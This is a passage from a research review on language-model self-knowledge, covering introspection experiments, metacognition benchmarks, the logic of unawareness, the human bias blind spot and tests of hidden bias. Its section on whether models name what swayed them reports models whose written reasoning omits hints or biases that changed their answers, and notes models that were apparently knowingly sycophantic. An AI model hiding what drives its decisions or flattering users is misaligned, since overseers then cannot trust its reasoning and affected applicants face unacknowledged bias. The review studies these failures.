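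At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, it denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean was calm.

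Lindsey also tested whether a model can recognise its own words by inserting "bread" into a reply where it did not belong. The model said that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" direction to the activations before that point as well, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text, which is relevant to whether a model can treat an essay as its own.

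Singh and colleagues doubt that models detect the injection itself. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported an injected thought in these trials. When asked to choose between the two explanations, the models could not reliably tell whether the prompt or their activations had been changed. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. The researchers could not run the same test on Lindsey's Claude models.

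Detecting that something is unusual can still depend on a model's own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability in Gemma 3 27B to a mechanism much like the one that controls refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features make the model answer "no" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. The mechanism first appears during post-training, which also seems to hide part of the ability. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

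A model's denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of detection in a Qwen model's internal states even when its answers denied any injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

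None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact, and a missing fact may leave no unusual trace in the model's activations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report signals that arise in ordinary processing. The components that detect anomalies were also involved in these reports, which suggests a possible connection between detecting anomalies and noticing a missing fact.

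### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested more directly whether models can recognise their limits. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, and separately had it try to answer.

The models largely agreed about which factual questions they could answer, and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes". One model might answer "yes" for half the questions and another for 80 per cent, but the second would include nearly all the questions the first did. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the models' confidence.

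Models could each draw on their own states and still agree about which questions they can answer, because they may have learned the same things. Moran and Whiting therefore examined the cases in which two models disagreed. If the models have self-knowledge, then when Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get it right. They measured the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success, which is 1 when the two match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

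The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. Even this small relationship disappeared among models of similar accuracy, so it had apparently come from differences in overall ability. For example, a strong model that always says "yes" and a weak one that always says "no" would score well if their results were combined, although neither can tell one question from another.

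Another set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that remained when the models were equally accurate. But the relationship was strong only in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. Many of the reasoning models had solved the problem in their written reasoning before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this, because they are looking for a judgement that a model makes without trying the problem. That restriction is sensible for their purpose, though people also often find out whether they know something by trying to remember it.

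They also asked some models the same confidence question 20 times, and compared the result with the average judgement of all the models. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the group average predicted Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.75, while Haiku's own judgements predicted it with an AUROC of 0.62. A model beat the group in only one of seven such comparisons, by 0.002. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so the group's advantage does not prove that Haiku has no self-knowledge.

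The main analysis used one "yes" or "no" per model for each question, so it could miss a weak signal that a percentage would show. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may not apply to Gemini 4 Carbon.

### How the results fit together

Predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it is right. Suppose a model would say that a poet was born in Porto, but she was born in Lisbon. The model could silently work out "Porto" and correctly predict that its answer will begin with P. It could do this without knowing whether the answer is true, because that depends on the world as well as on the model. So Binder and colleagues' models could have an advantage in predicting their own words even though Moran and Whiting's models had almost none in predicting their own successes.

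Training also affects how well models predict themselves. Before they were trained to do so, Binder and colleagues' models could barely predict their own behaviour, which is consistent with what Song, Mahowald and Hu found in models without such training. The early Anthropic study that trained models to estimate P(IK) also compared how well models predicted their own success with how well they predicted other models' success. Binder and colleagues describe its results as mixed but generally positive.

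Ackerman's findings are consistent with Moran and Whiting's if the signal that remained in the Delegate Game was mostly a sense of what language models find hard. Alternatively, models may be able to act on a private signal that they do not express when asked about their confidence. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding other models' results on each question to Ackerman's analysis. If the correlation disappeared, the first explanation would be right.

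Lindsey's result is compatible with all the others, because a model may detect a strong, artificial disturbance in its activations without detecting the ordinary difference between recalling a fact and making one up.

### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train self-knowledge directly. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. They do this with many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and score every copy:

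| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

They then combine the changes, giving more weight to those that scored well, and repeat the process. A model can't raise its score by deliberately answering wrongly, because a right answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one.

To measure the result, they use

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

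The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model says it knows, and the false alarm rate is the same share for the questions it gets wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases gets a d′ of 0, however often it says it. From Park and colleagues' figures one can work out both rates for the small model Qwen2.5 3B:

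| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| After training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.94. The small model also became better at saying "I don't know" instead of answering, although it had not practised this. Its choice to answer or abstain matched what it knew 78 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent.

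Such reports can still count as self-knowledge if a model learned to make them through training. Children learn from other people when to say "I'm hungry", and the report is still introspective if hunger causes it. But Qwen may have learned only which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. That would be a true belief about itself, yet another model could learn it from Qwen's record of successes and failures. Park and colleagues did not train a second model on that record, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

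They tried to rule out reliance on familiar topics. They taught a smaller Qwen model half of a set of facts about invented events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This looks like good evidence that the model's judgement draws on its own states, because how well known a fact is in the real world can't indicate which invented facts a particular model has learned.

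However, the model answered 51.1 per cent of these questions correctly, so if it had always said that it did not know, its judgements of its own knowledge would have been right 48.9 per cent of the time. They were right 49.0 per cent of the time, so it seems to have claimed to know hardly any of the answers, and a d′ calculated from so few claims is unreliable.

Even when a model accurately reports something about itself that no outsider could, it might be relying on memory rather than monitoring its own states. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different considerations. The models later reported these weights accurately. They may have been monitoring their decisions, or they may have stored a description of themselves during training, as someone can know their blood group without sensing it.

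### What a decisive test would control for

A decisive test would keep the question the same and vary only what the model knows. Researchers could teach two copies of a model different facts about the same invented people. One copy might learn where a painter was born, and the other what the painter's father did for a living. The researchers would then ask both copies whether they know the painter's birthplace. The question would appear equally hard to both, and the painter's name should be about equally familiar. If, across many people and facts, only the copy that had learned the fact said it knew it, its answers would have to depend on what it had stored.

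The researchers should not train either copy to report what it knows about these people. They should ask about equal numbers of known and unknown facts, so that a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" does not raise a copy's score above chance. Some trials should require an immediate answer and others should allow written reasoning, because a model that writes out an attempt can judge that text as any reader would.

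Each copy could also act as the other's outside observer. It would be given the same questions and a record of some of the other copy's successes and failures, and would predict the rest. If its predictions were as accurate as the other copy's judgements of itself, the self-reports would fail the test that Song, Lederman and colleagues propose.

A copy that passed might still be looking up the birthplace and saying "yes" when it finds one, without representing itself as knowing anything. Researchers could test this by looking for the internal state that produces the "yes" and suppressing it without disturbing the fact. If the copy then denied knowing the birthplace but still gave it correctly when asked, the report and the fact would depend on separate states. Singh and colleagues treat such a separation as a sign that one state represents another, but not as part of the definition. The separation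 should be easier to look for in a language model than in a monkey, because researchers can read and change all of the model's activations.

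## Whether a system can recognise a bias or a gap it has not represented

The tests of self-knowledge described so far all began with a question. A model asked where a painter was born can search for the answer and fail to find it. But a system that has never considered a fact or suspected a bias has nothing to search for. Logicians and economists have worked out what follows from this, and their results apply to people as much as to machines.

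### Not knowing that one does not know

Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p". Many models of knowledge include a principle called negative introspection:

¬Kp → K¬Kp

Negative introspection means that an agent who does not know p knows that they do not know it. The principle suits a card player who can't see an opponent's hand but knows which cards it might contain. It fails for someone who has never thought of p. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) discusses an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Inspector Gregory is unaware that a dog did nothing in the night until Holmes draws attention to it.

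Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of possible states of the world. In each state, the agent treats some states as possible and knows whatever is true in all of them. Suppose there are two states, one where a dog barks and one where it is silent. If the dog barks, Gregory hears it. If it is silent, he doesn't think of barking at all, so he treats both states as possible.

| | The dog barks | The dog is silent |
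|---|---|---|
| States Gregory treats as possible | Barks | Barks, silent |
| He knows that it barked | Yes | No |
| He knows that he does not know this | No | No |

When the dog is silent, Gregory doesn't know that it barked. He also doesn't know that he lacks this knowledge, because he treats as possible a state in which he has it. Negative introspection fails, as it should, and the model seems to describe a man who is unaware of barking.

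However, Gregory is unaware only in the silent state, and he never treats that state as the only possible one. He therefore never knows that he is unaware, so "Gregory does not know that he is unaware of barking" is true in both states. In this kind of model, an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so Gregory knows this. But a man who has never thought of barking can't know this.

In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the problem is general. Fritz and Lederman set out the assumptions behind the proof:

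- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU-introspection: an agent never knows, of a particular thing, that they are unaware of it.
- AU-introspection: an agent who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

If these hold in every state, the agent is aware of everything. Suppose the agent is unaware of p. By AU-introspection, they are unaware of being unaware of p. By Plausibility, they then do not know that they do not know that they are unaware of p. But by KU-introspection, in every state they do not know that they are unaware of p, so by Necessitation they know that they do not know it, which is a contradiction. With a weaker form of Necessitation, an agent who knows anything is aware of everything.

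There are several ways to avoid this conclusion. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proposed adding states that describe the world as the agent sees it, in which even "the dog barked or it did not" may not be true. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) mentions models with more than one set of states, and *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) revises Necessitation. Fritz and Lederman keep ordinary logic but apply the assumptions about awareness only to states that stand for situations the model is meant to describe. They prove that an agent in such a state can be unaware of something. The assumptions may fail in the other states, which only represent what the agent can't rule out.

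Fritz and Lederman do not dispute KU-introspection for real situations. Nobody can think "I am unaware that the dog was silent", because having the thought would make them aware of it. But the assumption does not rule out the thought "there are things I am unaware of", which names none of them.

They also distinguish attending to something from having the concepts needed to think about it. Gregory had the concepts but wasn't attending. A language model trained on much of the internet has presumably met the concept of sexism, so a question could direct its attention to sexism in its own decisions. A question can't help in the same way with a bias that nobody has described.

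### Inferring a gap from what one would know

A failed search can mean that something does not exist or only that the system has no record of it. Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied this in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, using SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography. They distinguished closed worlds, where the record is complete, from open ones, where it may not be. If a complete catalogue of Moon rocks lists no basalt, the astronauts brought none back. But "I don't know" is a better answer than "no" when a program's incomplete memory lists no volcanoes in the United States.

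In an open world, SCHOLAR could still reach a probable "no" through what Collins and colleagues call a lack-of-knowledge inference. When someone asked whether Guyana produced rubber, the program compared what it had stored about Guyana's crops with the importance of rubber in Peru and Colombia, which it had stored as producers. The more it had stored about Guyana, and the more important rubber was in the other two countries, the more likely it was that the program would have had a record of Guyanese rubber if there were any. People reason similarly and can be wrong. When asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil, one person replied "Not particularly", although other countries there were making money from it.

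As with Mazor's unfamiliar name, the conclusion depends on whether the agent is right about what it would know. If SCHOLAR had little information about Guyana, its failure to find rubber would reveal a gap in its memory rather than a fact about Guyana.

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, argued that a robot will often have to conclude that its memory can't settle a question and that it must look elsewhere. He sketched a logical language in which a robot could represent facts about its own state of mind. A program can't establish that it doesn't know whether a statement is true just by searching and failing, since a longer search might succeed. A stronger method is to describe two situations that fit everything the program knows, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. *Circumscriptive Ignorance* formalises another method, which assumes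 that only a limited amount of information or a limited number of strategies is available.

These methods all need a particular question, but a system can use statistics to estimate gaps that nobody has asked about. Suppose two proofreaders check a book independently. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second found half of the first one's errors, so if the second finds about half of all errors, the book has about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about five that neither found. Kalai and colleagues similarly use facts that appear only once in a text to estimate what the text leaves out.

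The estimate is too low if the proofreaders tend to miss the same errors, as two copies of one language model would.

### The human bias blind spot

People can accept that everyone has biases without finding any particular one in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students as "effects" or "tendencies". One was the tendency to justify a free choice after making it, which dissonance theory predicts. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might have grounds to think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves as less susceptible, but by a smaller margin (5.05 against 5.85).

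Self-flattery can't fully explain why people think they are less biased than others, because students rated themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People discover these weaknesses when they feel nervous or miss a deadline. In a survey of 76 airport travellers, people claimed to be less biased than others only for the biases that independent raters had judged hard to notice in oneself. But most of these biases were also the more embarrassing ones, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of self-flattery from that of failing to notice a bias.

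Describing a bias to people who have just shown it does not help them much to recognise it in themselves. In one study, 91 students rated their own characters, and 79 placed themselves above the average Stanford student. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this. Only 24 per cent of the 79 accepted that an objective measure would rate them less favourably, and 13 per cent said that they had been too modest. Some students really are better than average, so the study can't identify which of them were wrong.

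In a third study, pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence" and received invented scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score had the higher opinion of the test. These students thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced them (3.57).

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) attributes the bias blind spot partly to people's trust in introspection. People look inward for signs of bias, although bias tends to operate outside awareness. Someone who thinks "if I were biased, I would notice" and then notices nothing will conclude that they are fair. This is a lack-of-knowledge inference, and its first premise is false.

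### Whether models name what swayed them

A model's written reasoning, like a person's account of their own decision, can leave out something that influenced the choice. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

Researchers have since tested models trained to reason at length by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint when it changes the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found low rates of acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose rates differed by up to 50 percentage points and also varied with the type of hint. The paper notes evidence that reasoning can reflect a hint's influence without naming it, so a search for explicit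 mentions may miss some honest answers.

In these experiments, researchers chose the influence themselves. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. They had one language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and suggest features that might affect a decision. For each feature, they created pairs of applications that were meant to differ in nothing else, and gave them to seven other models. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it met two conditions:

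1. It changed decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
2. The model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model wrote in one version that the applicant's debt was an insurmountable concern, and in the other that good credit outweighed the same debt. Overall, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 92 more approvals in 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. The method also showed that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description did not mention languages.

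A model can mention a feature without recognising its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But on loan applications, Grok described such details as irrelevant, which the researchers counted as a mention. An omission is also ambiguous, because the model may not have represented the influence, or may have represented it and left it out.

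Some biases are invisible in any single decision. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes models that had to choose between two activities at random but favoured one of them. Suppose a share b of the choices comes from the preference and the rest are truly random. The model then picks its favourite with probability

p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2(p − 0.5)

If a model picks the favourite 70 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of its choices are biased. The models rarely reported this bias, and instead described their choices as random or as their best attempt at randomness. But a model that sees only one conversation couldn't discover the pattern by inspecting its choice, just as you can't tell from one toss that a coin is unfair.

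Knowing about a bias does not prevent it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o and Qwen gave more weight to losses than to equal gains, even when the prompt had described this as a bias. When the prompt included a detailed scientific report, the size of the bias in the report predicted the size of the model's own bias. The models apparently treated the description as an example to follow.

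### Tendencies that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that nobody has named to them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a gamble to a smaller but certain reward. The training included no self-descriptions, but the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced this with a very small change to one layer of each model. They classified all the answers about risk as self-aware, and 85 per cent of the answers from a model trained to write insecure code. In a game where the model tries to make someone say a secret word, they classified 66 per cent of answers as self-aware for one word and 56 per cent for another. Adding a single direction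 to the activations, with no change to the weights, worked about as well.

This explains how a report and a behaviour could share a cause. A direction that pushes a model towards gambles could also push it towards the word "risk". One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a model could answer "risk" because of that push, without examining itself. Lindsey, however, thinks that the awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. If so, the mechanism does not seem to be general, because the directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and substituting one for the other produced self-aware answers only 10 to 22 per cent of the time.

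A simple push does less to explain how some models accurately reported the random weights they gave to different considerations. According to *Self-Interpretability* (2025), those weights never appeared in the training examples, and the models could not have guessed them from common sense. Training on accurate reports also helped models describe weights that the researchers had not instilled. Singh and colleagues object that such training may install a new reporting mechanism for the task rather than reveal an existing ability.

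Ordinary biases may be harder for a model to report than a consistent preference for risk. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that models are less aware of a behaviour when it appears only after a trigger. A model that rates women lower in only some decisions may not have a consistent tendency that it could report.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested tendencies of this more ordinary kind, including sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users) and discrimination in decisions. Models in four families learned to predict their own replies to single prompts, as Binder and colleagues' models had, but their knowledge of how they behave across situations did not improve. A model might therefore predict correctly that it would reject Mary without knowing that it rejects women more often than equally qualified men, because knowing this would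 require comparing many decisions.

Models' general descriptions of themselves also predict their behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 questions about habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Contreras derived five traits from the answers, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on each trait. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged only 0.09. The raters could see real differences, because their ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of language models. For caution, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with so few models even this could be chance.

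These correlations compare models with one another, so they do not test whether a model knows which of its own tendencies are strongest. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) examined each model separately and also found an inconsistent relationship, negative for several traits. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5 per cent of the scale and made the altruistic choice 65.6 per cent of the time. This does not show that they overrated themselves, because a rating and a share of choices are different quantities. The correlation between self-rated altruism and altruistic choices was 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

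Training may help a system recognise a specific influence on its answers. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports on models trained to explain how hints affected their answers, using explanations that described the original model's behaviour. As training changed the models, their explanations came to fit their own new behaviour better than the original behaviour. But someone had to choose hints as the influence to explain.

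### What outside measurement can supply

A person who wants to know how they would have judged Mary without knowing her sex has to imagine it, but researchers can run the same language model again without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each decision, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race.

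For each version they measured log[P(yes)/P(no)], and then calculated how far the answer was from the one the model gave when it really lacked the information. On this scale, a shift of 3.85 turns even odds into odds of 47 to 1. They also tried several instructions that were meant to remove the influence of race and gender. The average distances were:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
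| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blinded answers, which they gave without the information, and directly asking them to imagine not knowing it moved them furthest. The instructions did reduce some differences between groups, so they had some value for fairness. But the models were poor at estimating what they would have decided without the information.

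Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer from a copy that had seen only the redacted version. The models mostly adopted it, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group. In a similar test on disputes between the user and another person, models accepted the copy's verdict somewhat more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent against 76 per cent for GPT-4.1). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but an unrecognised preference for the user could also have affected how the models weighed the verdict.

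This method works only for information that someone has thought to remove. Arcuschin and colleagues' search covers a wider range of features, but it is also limited to those that a language model suggests. When they secretly instructed a model to have specific biases, the search detected 85 per cent of them. The researchers had chosen these biases themselves, so the figure does not cover features that nobody would propose.

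Outside observers can also predict a person's conduct without knowing what distorts it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes studies in which observers predicted a person's completion time for a task more accurately than that person did, partly because they drew more on past experience, and they did not have to identify the cause of the delay. Outsiders' predictions can still be wrong, however. The same paper reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

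An outside judge may also share the system's blind spot. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used only language models as judges might have thought that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

Comparing decisions with later results provides a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion. An admissions office could compare the grades its program predicted with the grades students earned, and sort the errors by everything in the students' records. If the program had underestimated women, the errors would show it even if nobody had suspected a bias. The program could then report the bias correctly, though only from a result that anyone else could read. The office would still learn nothing directly about applicants like Mary, because students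 it rejects never earn grades there.
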